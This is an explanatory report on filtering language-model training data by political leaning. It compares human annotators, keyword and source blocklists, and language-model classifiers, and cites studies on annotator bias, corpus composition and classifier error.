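Shared bias is a concern because readers use clues outside the argument. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) had ten coders each label 200 manifesto statements on immigration. They attached party names to the statements at random and left some unnamed. Coders were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration when it carried the Greens' name. The name of a populist radical-right party made them less likely to choose the anti-immigration label, the opposite of what the party's reputation would suggest. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The results suggest that coders relied on the names mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

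A developer could hide the author and publication from labellers. This would probably help with the immigration statements, but it would make satire harder to recognise.

Politicians named in the text can have a similar influence, and hiding their names would require rewriting the document. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) estimates how the sentiment of political news articles affects the ideology that human experts and language models assign to them. Sentiment towards Democratic figures such as Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton shifted the labels leftward, and sentiment towards Donald Trump and the Republican Party shifted them rightward. General topics such as elections had no significant effect, although they appeared in more articles. An annotator might reasonably treat praise for a politician as evidence of overall political leaning, but it is a mistake to treat it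 as evidence of policy stances, because an article can admire Biden's character and oppose all his policies.

Labellers' own politics also affect how they label. By 2022, research on toxic language had established that ratings depend partly on the rater, as Sirotkina recounts in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), citing Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues among others. Newer studies have compared labellers by party. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Americans labelled comments on news about LGBTQ+ people as positive or negative towards that community. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans, although everyone had the same comments and guidelines.

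Raters' politics sometimes have little effect on their labels. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and Independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled a comment's subject, but not to their labels for vaccination status or regret. Even on the subject label, Democrats agreed with Republicans (kappa 0.509) about as well as with Independents (0.514), so most of the disagreement had some other cause. *Ideological asymmetries in online hostility, intimidation, obscenity, and prejudice* reports practically no correlation between raters' ideology and their labels for hateful tweets. More liberal raters found more stereotypes, but the correlation of 0.136 corresponds to less than 2% of the variation. The study's raters leaned liberal on average, so it is a weak test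 of how much liberals and conservatives differ.

None of these three studies asked people to label policy stances, and us-versus-them questions about hostility may provoke more partisanship than a question about the minimum wage. But even a modest effect matters for a filter if it always runs in the same direction, because a team made up mostly of progressives, or mostly of conservatives, would make the same kind of mistake across the whole corpus.

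### Carelessness and disagreement about the concept

Two people can disagree about a label because one of them was careless or because they understand the concept differently. Sirotkina similarly distinguishes disagreement that better design can reduce, such as confusion over overlapping categories, from disagreement that follows from people's political and social identities. Many disagreements involve both.

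Asking people to label the same documents again a few weeks later can help to distinguish carelessness from consistent differences in judgement. A careless labeller will often contradict their earlier answers. If a progressive and a conservative each repeat their own answers and still differ from each other, more practice is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

*POLAR* (2025), a collection of texts in many languages labelled for polarisation, includes a text that asks whether readers agree that new citizens should have to wait ten years to vote. The annotators disagreed about whether it was polarising. A better codebook could probably settle this borderline case. For a stance filter, a developer could add a rule that a question doesn't count as support unless the surrounding text answers it. Labellers of any political view could apply that rule after some practice.

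The news reports about crimes by immigrants, which divided the progressive and conservative readers in the earlier example, are harder to resolve. A new rule could raise kappa by making both readers give the same answer, but the rule would be based on one reader's view of what an argument is. The same would happen with reports about police violence, though the two readers would probably swap answers.

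This is why a high kappa can mislead. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) show in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that the common practice of revising a coding scheme until agreement passes some arbitrary threshold, then settling the remaining disputes arbitrarily, can severely bias estimates. A developer who dropped every category that labellers argued about would have a reliable criterion, but it might cover only slogans and party platforms.

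### One label or several

Most projects reduce the labellers' answers to a single label, often by majority vote. Sirotkina objects that this treats disagreement as error and favours whichever group supplies the most labellers. Sirotkina trained a classifier to predict how different groups will judge a political image, rather than give it one score, using about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 American adults. Images may divide people differently from text, but the objection to majority voting applies equally to documents.

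Suppose five people label one of the crime reports, and the three progressives call it an argument for fewer immigrants while the two conservatives call it news. The filter follows the majority and removes the report. If the panel had three conservatives and two progressives who split the same way, the filter would keep it. If the dataset records only the final label, nobody can later tell that the result depended on who was on the panel.

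Keeping all five labels, along with the labellers' politics, would at least show the dispute. With this data, a developer could also train a classifier to predict the share of people who would flag a document. Sirotkina notes that this requires only a small change to the usual training procedure.

But a filter must either keep a document or remove it, so someone has to choose a rule for turning the share of labellers who flag it into a decision. Removing whatever any labeller flags would catch more of the disputed documents, but it would also delete more text that others consider harmless. A stricter rule might remove a document only if most of the progressives and most of the conservatives flag it. That rule would keep the crime reports and remove an open call to close the border, and it would likewise keep disputed arguments on the left and remove undisputed ones. It would also leave in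 a good deal of text that one side sincerely regards as propaganda.

### The cost of reading a corpus

Ceron and colleagues paid their outside annotator 15 euros an hour to label 200 documents. The work took 22 hours and cost 330 euros, or 6.6 minutes and 1.65 euros per document. At the same rate, labeling the 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo pool once would cost about 16 billion euros and take more than a billion hours. That is a year's work for about 590,000 people, each working 1,800 hours. Having two people label each document would require twice as many workers.

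Checking a document against one criterion would take less time than checking it against eight policies. In *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), the researchers needed about a minute to label each short political sample. Using that rate as a lower estimate, one reading of the pool would still take about 160 million hours and cost 2.4 billion euros. Ceron and colleagues' political-leaning classifier took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to label 100,000 documents, which would take a person about 1,700 hours at a minute each.

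Human labels are affordable for training a classifier and for checking its work on a sample. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 97,696 posts about the 2024 American election for categories such as conspiracy and satire, and 34 paid workers labelled 1,000 of the posts as a check. The researchers cite simulations suggesting that about 1% of a dataset is enough for such a check if the human labels reach a reliability of 0.7. Their workers averaged 0.62 on a measure similar to kappa, even with the best set of labels for each category. Even if the labels were reliable enough, 1% of the Olmo pool would be 97 million documents.

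An audit's margin of error depends mainly on the number of documents sampled, and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. By reading 400 randomly chosen documents flagged by a filter, people can estimate the filter's precision to within about five percentage points. At STANCEPOL rates, one labeller would take 44 hours to do this, at a cost of 660 euros.

Estimating recall is much more expensive, because the missed documents are scattered among those the filter kept. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, the filter left 20 relevant documents among 9,460 irrelevant ones. To find 100 such misses, a labeller would have to read about 47,000 unflagged documents, which at the same rate would take more than 5,000 hours and cost about 78,000 euros.

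## What do keyword lists and source lists catch and miss?

People cannot read a whole corpus, so a program has to classify nearly every document. The two methods that take the least computation are searching each document for words on a list and looking up the website that published it, neither of which involves interpreting the text.

A word filter applies a vocabulary definition, like the one in the six-document example. A developer targeting the left might list "corporate welfare" and "wealthy elite", and one targeting the right might list "government overreach" and "job creators". The terms are easy to search for but harder to choose, because each should be much more common in the unwanted documents than in the rest of the corpus.

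### How researchers find partisan phrases

A developer could borrow a statistical method from economics instead of guessing. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of American newspapers by comparing each paper's language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. It found that readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less.

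Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) set out the method in an earlier working paper of the same title. They took the record of speeches in Congress in 2005, dropped very common words, reduced the others to their stems and counted every two-word and three-word phrase by party. They then scored each phrase with a version of the chi-squared statistic, a standard test of whether two groups differ:

score = (ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

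Here a and b are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and c and d are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The score is zero when both parties use the phrase at the same rate. Suppose each party's members say 10,000 phrases. Republicans use one phrase once, and Democrats never use it. Republicans use a second phrase 90 times, and Democrats use it 10 times. Although the first phrase looks more one-sided, the second scores about 64 times as high, because a single use could easily be an accident.

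Next, the economists discarded phrases, such as "yield the remainder of my time", that were too rare or too common in newspapers, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest. "Death tax", "tax relief" and "global war on terror" were classed as Republican, and "estate tax", "tax cuts for the wealthy" and "bring our troops home" as Democratic. The economists weighted each phrase by how its use rose or fell with the Republican vote in a speaker's constituency. With these weights, they could estimate how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

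For members of Congress, the estimates had a correlation of just over 0.6 with the constituency's vote. For 101 newspapers, the correlation with political-leaning ratings from users of a media website was only 0.20. A perfect match was never likely, because most newspapers had few ratings and the users were also judging editorials, which the method left out. But even these estimates drew on an average of almost 14,000 uses of the phrases per newspaper, while a web page might contain only one.

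### Why partisan phrases make poor criteria

Political opponents use each other's words. In the House of Representatives in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Attributing every "death tax" to a Republican would have been right 91% of the time, and attributing every "estate tax" to a Democrat would have been right 81% of the time. These rates are unusually high because Republican leaders had trained their members to say "death tax".

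Newspapers use partisan terms less consistently. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" ten times as often as "death tax", while the *Washington Times*, which has a conservative reputation, used it twice as often as "death tax". These ratios put the newspapers in the expected order. But a filter that deleted every article containing "estate tax" would also remove much of the *Washington Times*'s coverage, as well as guides to writing a will that mention the term.

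A phrase can also distinguish the parties without expressing an opinion. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because its score lay more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Most of its matches were for "African American", a phrase that strongly predicted liberal views in Congress. The *Defender* is a Black newspaper, so it was largely naming the people it wrote about. Their Republican phrases included "Saddam Hussein" and "Iraqi people", which would appear in almost any history of the Iraq war, including one by an opponent of the war.

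Partisan vocabulary changes, sometimes by design. In 2005, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates discussing a plan to reform Social Security to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. An observer who knew their statistical model could have correctly guessed a speaker's party from one minute of speech 57% of the time in 1989–1990 and 73% of the time in 2007–2009. Most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same topic. Even in 2007–2009, more than a quarter of the guesses would have been wrong, although every speaker was a professional politician from one of two parties.

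Gentzkow and colleagues also warn that speakers choose among so many phrases that one party will say many of them more often by chance. When the researchers did not correct for this, partisanship seemed no higher in recent years than in the past. A developer who built left-wing and right-wing keyword lists by comparing a few thousand articles from each side would probably include accidental phrases in both.

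The most serious recall problem for keyword lists is that much political argument needs no special vocabulary. "Anyone who works forty hours a week should be able to pay the rent" supports a higher minimum wage. "People who waited years for a visa should not lose their place to people who crossed at night" supports stricter border control. Neither sentence contains a word likely to be on such a list. Adding "rent" or "visa" would catch them, but would also catch property listings and travel advice. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff in research on news, where counting keywords scales well but misses much of the context that makes an article slanted.

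Keywords are better at finding a topic than at identifying which side a document takes. *From Data to Model in Bias* (Jaebeom You and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 politically sensitive topics in C4, a web corpus behind Google models such as T5 and PaLM. According to Ceron and colleagues, the study used keywords on very specific topics to find political content. Language models playing people with different political outlooks then judged the text, so the keywords did not have to identify its side. The study found strong progressive leanings on social topics such as gender equality and abortion rights, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. The choice of keywords can still affect such a result, since searches for "reproductive rights" and "unborn child" would return different documents about abortion.

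### What blocklists have removed in practice

C4 also provides the best-known example of a word filter applied to training data. Its builders removed text containing any word on a list of obscene terms associated with the image company Shutterstock. They released the corpus with and without the filtering, which made the effects easier for outsiders to study. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, a 2021 study of the corpus by Dodge and colleagues linked the filtering to a reduction in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination.

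A list of obscenities can have this effect without naming any group. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the same list on newer web pages, "sex" was among its five most frequent matches. The word appears in pornography, as well as in progressive leaflets on sex education and conservative sermons on abstinence.

Besides surveying technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified the people mentioned in each sample, an average of about 128,000 mentions per sample, and used public databases to sort them by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their table covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran the filters on the text that mentioned these people and counted how many mentions the filters removed.

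| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
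| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five filters aimed at harmful text removed the largest share of mentions from a group of women, although for Perspective the difference is negligible. Pornography partly explains this. The occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was "pornographic actor", which was not among that group's most common occupations in the unfiltered text. A developer may want to remove such pages, but doing so also changes how often, and in what roles, women appear in the corpus. Nobody has published a similar count for a political word list. The *Chicago Defender* example suggests one group that a list of Democratic phrases could affect, and a list of Republican phrases might similarly affect evangelical Christians.

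The last two filters in the table keep documents that resemble examples of good writing, taken from either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They removed far more text than the other filters and affected men more. But they kept most of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, more than 90% for the Wikipedia version and 69% for the OpenWebText version. So an ordinary quality filter could change a corpus much more than a list of forbidden words, even though nobody intended it to remove any particular kind of content.

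Filters with the same stated purpose also removed different text. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual terms, while HateBase, a list of hate speech, matched terms connected with race and misogyny. HateBase's five most frequent matches also included "slave" and "married to", so it probably flagged many history pages and wedding announcements. The classifiers disagreed too. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Together, they flagged about 3,900 different sentences and agreed on about a quarter of them. Two developers could both truthfully report that they had filtered out toxic language, even if they had deleted mostly different sentences. "Extremist" and "partisan" are no more precise than "toxic", so political filters are likely to have the same problem.

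### Removing whole websites

A source filter classifies a document by its web address, not its text. It reduces the address to the main domain, such as cnn.com, and looks that up in a table of ratings. The developer then deletes everything from outlets with a certain rating, or attaches the rating to each document as a label. Companies such as AllSides and Ad Fontes already rate news outlets on a left–right scale, so the developer may not have to write the table.

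Filtering by source treats every article as if it had its outlet's politics. A developer who removed a conservative newspaper or a progressive magazine for its editorials would also lose its football reports, court reporting, film reviews, and any columns by or interviews with people on the other side. Haider and colleagues object that a fixed rating hides how an outlet's coverage varies by topic and changes over time. Their system uses a language model to rate each article without using the publisher's name. They collected over 140,000 prominent articles from ten large publishers in 2024. More than half were about politics, but even in an election year many covered business, sport, culture or disasters. Headlines often leaned more Republican than their articles, so slant can vary even within a single article.

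Outlet ratings also depend on what the rater measures. Gentzkow and Shapiro used phrases and placed the *Wall Street Journal*'s news coverage fairly far to the right. Groseclose and Milyo had earlier counted citations of think tanks and ranked the same newspaper as the most liberal in their sample. Editorials are also an unreliable guide to news slant, since Gentzkow and Shapiro found that a considerable part of its variation was unrelated to which candidates a newspaper endorsed.

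A source filter also misses political writing outside the rated outlets, such as blogs, forums and campaign sites. In Ceron and colleagues' Olmo 3 sample, 94 large American news outlets supplied 1.29% of the documents, while the researchers' classifier labelled about 6% of the sample as left- or right-leaning. A filter that removed all 94 outlets would therefore catch at most a little over a fifth of the leaning documents. A longer list would catch more, but someone would have to rate every site on it.

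### Which way does the news in a corpus lean?

Ceron and colleagues did not delete the matched documents. They used them to check their classifier's finding that left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the Olmo 3 sample and right-leaning outlets 0.20%, so 84.6% of the matched documents came from the left. In RefinedWeb, the corpus used for the Falcon 2 model, the share was 85.9%. (The researchers' description leaves it unclear whether these counts include articles that their classifier had called neutral.)

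This check is weaker than it looks because the result depends largely on how the researchers classed the outlets. They classed 74 of the 94 as left-leaning, so the left's share would have been 79% if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents. An outlet with three left-leaning articles, two right-leaning ones and 42 neutral ones would count as left-leaning, and so would every document it contributed to the corpus.

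A February 2026 report argues that the open web text available for training is skewed the other way, towards conservative and lower-quality material. News sites can tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay out. According to the press release *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), from Innovating for the Public Good, researchers checked how 153 American news and political sites treated 27 such crawlers, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of each site's leaning and factual reliability. Centre-left and highly factual outlets blocked crawlers most strictly, while conservative, far-right and less factual outlets blocked far fewer.

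The source has an interest in that conclusion. A public-affairs firm carried out the research, a political consultancy helped publish it, and the press release uses it to call for regulation. The release doesn't include blocking rates, so readers can't use it to judge the size of the difference. The basic pattern is plausible, though, and an outsider could check it in the sites' public instructions to crawlers.

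Both findings could be true. Ceron and colleagues counted documents already in a corpus, and the Olmo pool draws on 104 snapshots of the web. A publisher's later decision to block crawlers would not affect many of those snapshots. Innovating for the Public Good describes which sites currently allow collection. If left-leaning outlets publish much more text, they could still supply most of the news in a corpus after many of them had blocked crawlers. The baselines also differ. Ceron and colleagues compare the left's share with the right's, whereas Innovating for the Public Good compares what crawlers can collect with what outlets publish. Someone who wants equal amounts of left and right would see the left's blocking as a partial correction, while someone who wants the corpus to reflect published journalism would see it as a distortion.

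### What lists do well

Checking documents against a list of keywords or web addresses takes a tiny fraction of the computation that a classifier needs. At the speed of Ceron and colleagues' classifier, a single graphics processor would need about 266 years to label the 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo pool.

Anyone can also inspect and contest a list, unless the developer keeps it secret. Stranisci and Hardmeier could name the terms that caused most of the deletions, and a reader who sees "married to" among them knows what to fix. The reasons for a classifier's decisions are much harder to find. Written lists suit regulators because they are easy to inspect, and Chinese rules require developers to keep a keyword library. A newspaper that finds its name on a blocklist can ask to be removed, and a pro-life or pro-choice group can point out that a list contains its own vocabulary but not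 its opponents'.

Because a keyword list is explicit, two people who apply it will almost always agree on whether a document contains a phrase such as "death tax", but they may still disagree on whether the document argues against the tax.

A list is therefore safer for choosing documents to examine more closely than for deleting them. Even then, documents that the list misses never reach the classifier or the human reader. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter also began with a word list, but it probably missed little, because detailed instructions for growing a virus are hard to write without technical terms. But the sentences about rent and visas use only everyday words, so a political list would leave both in the corpus.

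## How well do classifiers find political leaning in a whole corpus?

Developers who want to select text by political position usually filter it with a classifier built on a language model. Such a model can often connect a complaint about the rent with an argument for a higher minimum wage, which a word list cannot do.

### An early method: trigger phrases

In 2021, most language models could predict text but could not reliably follow an instruction such as "label this article". In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) used prediction to test documents instead. They wrote short "trigger phrases" that summed up views they wanted to remove, such as a sentence accusing social justice activists of hating white people. They added each phrase after the opening of each document and used a language model to calculate how likely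 the phrase was to come next.

The score is p(t | d), the probability of trigger phrase t given document d. The model calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given all the text before it. A developer looking for arguments against immigration could append "The country should admit fewer immigrants" to every page. That sentence might have a probability of one in a million after a speech about closing the border and one in a billion after a recipe, so the speech would rank higher. To find arguments on the left, the developer could append "The state should raise the minimum wage" instead.

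Eleven employees of Cohere, the researchers' company, read samples of the results. They judged 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, about 14 times the 0.66% among those proposed for keeping. But 83.16% of the documents proposed for removal were harmless, and another 5.86% explained harmful views or argued against them. Rebuttals such as the professor's essay on Marx are at particular risk of removal, because they repeat the claims they rebut and the method scored only the first few hundred tokens of a document. Ngo and colleagues also warned that people could use trigger phrases to remove their opponents' speech.

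### Asking two models for a label

Newer models follow written instructions, so a developer can describe the categories and ask for a label. Ceron and colleagues labeled samples from six training datasets this way. They drew documents uniformly at random, in a single pass through each dataset. They left out the code and mathematics sections, then dropped text that was not in English. Their percentages therefore describe the English prose in a corpus, and political text makes up a smaller share of the whole corpus than they indicate.

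Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, read each document and answered with a single digit for left, neutral or right. If one model answered "neutral" and the other chose a side, the document got that side's label. If one answered "left" and the other "right", Gemma's answer counted. Each model alone found only about half of the left-leaning articles in a test set of news. Together they found 59%, while precision fell slightly, from about 0.86 to 0.83. The researchers favoured recall because they planned to run a stance classifier afterwards, which could discard false positives. A filter that deletes documents at this stage would lose its false positives permanently.

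Some models' performance depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers compared 14 prompts using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini, which they tested but did not use for this task, scored 0.74 with one prompt and 0.49 with another. They reported results for the chosen combination of model and prompt on the same 2,923 news articles they had used to choose it, so those results are probably slightly too high.

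| Test set | True label | Documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSLEAN (news articles) | Left | 1,148 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| NEWSLEAN | Neutral | 1,148 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| NEWSLEAN | Right | 627 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| STANCEPOL (web documents) | Left | 81 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| STANCEPOL | Right | 64 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On news, the most common error was labelling a leaning article as neutral, and this happened more often with left-leaning articles. The STANCEPOL results look better, but that test contained no neutral documents, so it could not show how often the classifier flags ordinary text. Its precision figures reflect only confusion between left and right, and imply that the classifier labelled about ten of the 81 left-leaning documents as right-leaning and two of the 64 right-leaning documents as left-leaning.

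The winning prompt also defines the sides in American terms. "Left" means a clear bias towards Democratic or progressive viewpoints, and "right" means a clear bias towards Republican or conservative ones. Yet in two of the pretraining corpora, Narendra Modi and India's governing party, the BJP, were one of the 20 most common topics in documents the classifier labelled left or right. These definitions don't make clear how to label an article that praises Modi's welfare schemes and Hindu nationalism.

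### What the classifier found

On average, the classifier labelled 5.4% of the documents in the four pretraining corpora as left or right. It found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Main pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Final part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
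| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 instruction data | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Ceron and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.73 to 1.82 for the ratio in Dolma 3. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier's recall on news held across Dolma 3 and there were no false positives, the true ratio would be about 2.25, because the classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning documents. False positives could move the ratio in either direction.

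In Dolma 3, documents labelled left were more likely to concern racial minorities, LGBTQ+ rights or affordable housing, and those labelled right were more likely to concern taxation, business or net neutrality. Another frequent topic among documents labelled right had "jesus", "church", "bible" and "lord" among its most typical words. Some of these documents may argue for conservative policies, but others could be ordinary sermons that the classifier labelled right-leaning because its prompt lists "traditional values" as a right-leaning position. This would be the same kind of mistake as labelling a union history left-wing because of its subject.

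The researchers also sorted 30,000 of the documents labelled neutral into topics, and most had nothing to do with politics. The largest groups included casual conversation, programming and arithmetic. About 2% fell into a group that their software named "Government and Elections". That group presumably contains balanced reporting and some partisan articles that the classifier missed, but the topic counts don't measure how much there is of each.

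### Why the test scores do not carry over

On NEWSLEAN, 83% of the articles that the classifier labelled left were left-leaning. Precision is likely to be lower in a whole pretraining corpus, because left-leaning articles probably make up a few per cent of it, compared with 39% of the test.

Suppose a developer runs the classifier on one million documents, 4% of which are left-leaning. With a recall of 0.59, the classifier finds 23,600 of these 40,000 documents and misses 16,400. Its precision then depends on how many of the other 960,000 documents it wrongly labels as left-leaning.

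| False positive rate | Wrongly labelled left | Total labelled left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 960 | 24,560 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,600 | 33,200 | 71% |
| 2% | 19,200 | 42,800 | 55% |

An increase of about two percentage points in the false positive rate is enough to turn a fairly accurate filter into one that is wrong almost half the time. The test results do not show which row applies. They imply that the classifier labelled about 139 of the 1,775 other NEWSLEAN articles as left, a false positive rate of nearly 8%. If that rate held for Dolma 3, the classifier would have labelled at least that share of its documents left, but it labelled only 3.84%. The rate must therefore be lower on the open web, plausibly because the neutral test articles came from news sites and many were probably about politics, while much of the web does not resemble partisan argument.

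Nobody has measured how much lower the false positive rate is, so the corpus counts are uncertain too. If recall is 0.59 and the false positive rate is 0.1%, a corpus in which the classifier labels 3.84% of documents left is actually about 6.3% left-leaning. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true share is 4.9%, and at 2% it is 3.2%. The reported share could therefore be well below the true share or somewhat above it. The same problem affects the count for the right.

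Recall may not carry over either. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, ran nine existing classifiers of political leaning on 12 datasets. One chose only between left and right, and its developer had trained it on political statements written by GPT-4. It scored 99 out of 100 on statements from that dataset, but between 43 and 58 on news, tweets, podcast descriptions and party platforms, where guessing would score about 50. It had apparently learned to recognise the two sides as GPT-4 portrays them, which helped little with text people wrote.

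The labels in a test set can also be wrong. In one of the 12 datasets, each news article from Common Crawl was labeled with its outlet's political rating. Volf and Simko ran the best available detector of political text on these articles, and it classified only a third as political. They read some of the rejected articles and confirmed that most were about something else. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to tell outlets apart by their nonpolitical articles, such as football reports.

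Testing the classifier on a random sample of the text it will filter remedies both problems. *HateDay* (2024) ran this kind of test on hate speech detectors, scoring them on a representative day of Twitter posts as well as on the usual academic datasets.

### When the filter misses more of one side

A developer who tries to be even-handed by deleting everything the classifier labels left or right can end up with a more lopsided corpus if the classifier finds one side more easily than the other.

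Suppose a corpus has 177 left-leaning documents for every 100 right-leaning ones, the ratio that the classifier found in Dolma 3. With recalls of 0.59 for the left and 0.75 for the right, the filter removes about 104 of the 177 and 75 of the 100. This leaves 73 left-leaning documents and 25 right-leaning ones, a ratio of about 2.9 to 1. The filtered corpus contains much less political text, but its balance has moved to the left. A classifier with lower recall for the right than for the left would move the balance to the right.

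This calculation assumes that 1.77 is the true ratio and that the recall figures for American news hold for the rest of the web. It also assumes that a document escapes deletion whenever the classifier mislabels it. This is too simple, because a filter that removes both left-leaning and right-leaning documents would still delete a left-leaning one mislabelled as right-leaning.

Counting wrong-side labels as deletions makes a large difference on STANCEPOL. The filter would then have removed 76 of the 81 left-leaning documents and 59 of the 64 right-leaning ones. At those rates, the remainder would have about 1.4 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, so the filter would have made the corpus slightly more balanced. This estimate depends on only five missed documents per side, so it is much less certain than the news figures. Still, the two results point in opposite directions, and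 a developer could not know which to expect without testing the filter on their own corpus.

### Party names and politicians' names

A classifier can also label the same argument differently depending on who makes it. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated the Austrian experiment in which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had attached party names to statements on immigration. In the repeat, four language models labelled each of the 200 statements without a party name and with each of four party names.

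The Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the name of the Freedom Party, on the radical right, lowered it by 15.9. Unlike the human coders, the models also responded to mainstream parties. The centre-left party's name raised the probability of a positive label by 6.7 points, and the centre-right party's name had a smaller effect in the other direction. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers analysed people and models with comparable statistics, the Greens' name had about twice as large an effect on the models, at 46 points compared with 22. (In the human data too, the Freedom Party's name made coders more likely to choose the negative label, not less.)

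A party name can be useful evidence about what a vague statement means. But a filter influenced by party names would be hard to defend, because it could delete a sentence from one party's manifesto and keep the identical sentence in another's.

The four models in that experiment, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 generations, are now old, but larger models may still have the same problem. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models to judge the sentiment towards each politician. The models tended to give more positive labels to politicians on the left and more negative labels to those on the far right. Larger models showed stronger and more consistent bias. Replacing the real names with plausible fictional ones reduced this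 bias but did not remove it.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* found that models without special training relied on sentiment towards partisan figures and topics two to three times as heavily as expert human labellers did. The study coded left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2. A shift from fairly negative to fairly positive sentiment towards Donald Trump moved the human labels by an estimated 0.14, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for Llama 3.3. Further training on human labels reduced the effect for GPT-4o-mini to 0.16. A developer with a few thousand good human labels can therefore correct much of this bias, but the model would also reproduce any biases the labellers shared.

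### Drifting towards neutral

Some models avoid assigning strong positions. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) gave three small models 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it according to human labels. The models put that share at between 28% and 44% and labelled too many tweets as taking no position. None of Kotte's four prompts came within 13 points of the human figure. A filter built on these models would have missed many conservative arguments about abortion, whereas Ceron and colleagues' classifier missed more text on the left. Both usually erred by labelling opinions as neutral.

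Kotte also shows that a model can estimate the total correctly while mislabeling many individual texts. One model estimated that 43% of a sample of 500 tweets was hate speech, the same share as in the human labels. Based on its error rates, it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 that weren't hateful. If a filter had deleted the tweets it flagged, almost a third of the deletions would have been mistakes.

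### Does the model follow the written definition?

A developer who has written a careful criterion needs the model to apply it rather than some other idea of the category. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shuffling the definitions in three political codebooks. For example, the label "rally" might be paired with the definition of a march. A model that relied on the written definitions would change its answers to match.

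Answers from Mistral-7B, a small model, matched the shuffled definitions for only 3% to 13% of documents, depending on the codebook, and matched the label's original meaning for 21% to 56%. Most of the remaining answers matched neither. Further training on labelled examples made models more accurate under the original codebook, but in all six comparisons it also made them stick more closely to the original meanings. A high score on a test set therefore does not prove that a model is using the definition.

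A developer might define "left-wing" as arguing for at least one of four listed policies, but receive labels based on whatever the model already associates with "left-wing". A label such as "argues for a higher minimum wage" reduces this risk because its name and definition mean the same thing. Labelled examples also help. Mishra and colleagues found that models followed the shuffled definitions much more often when given examples that matched them.

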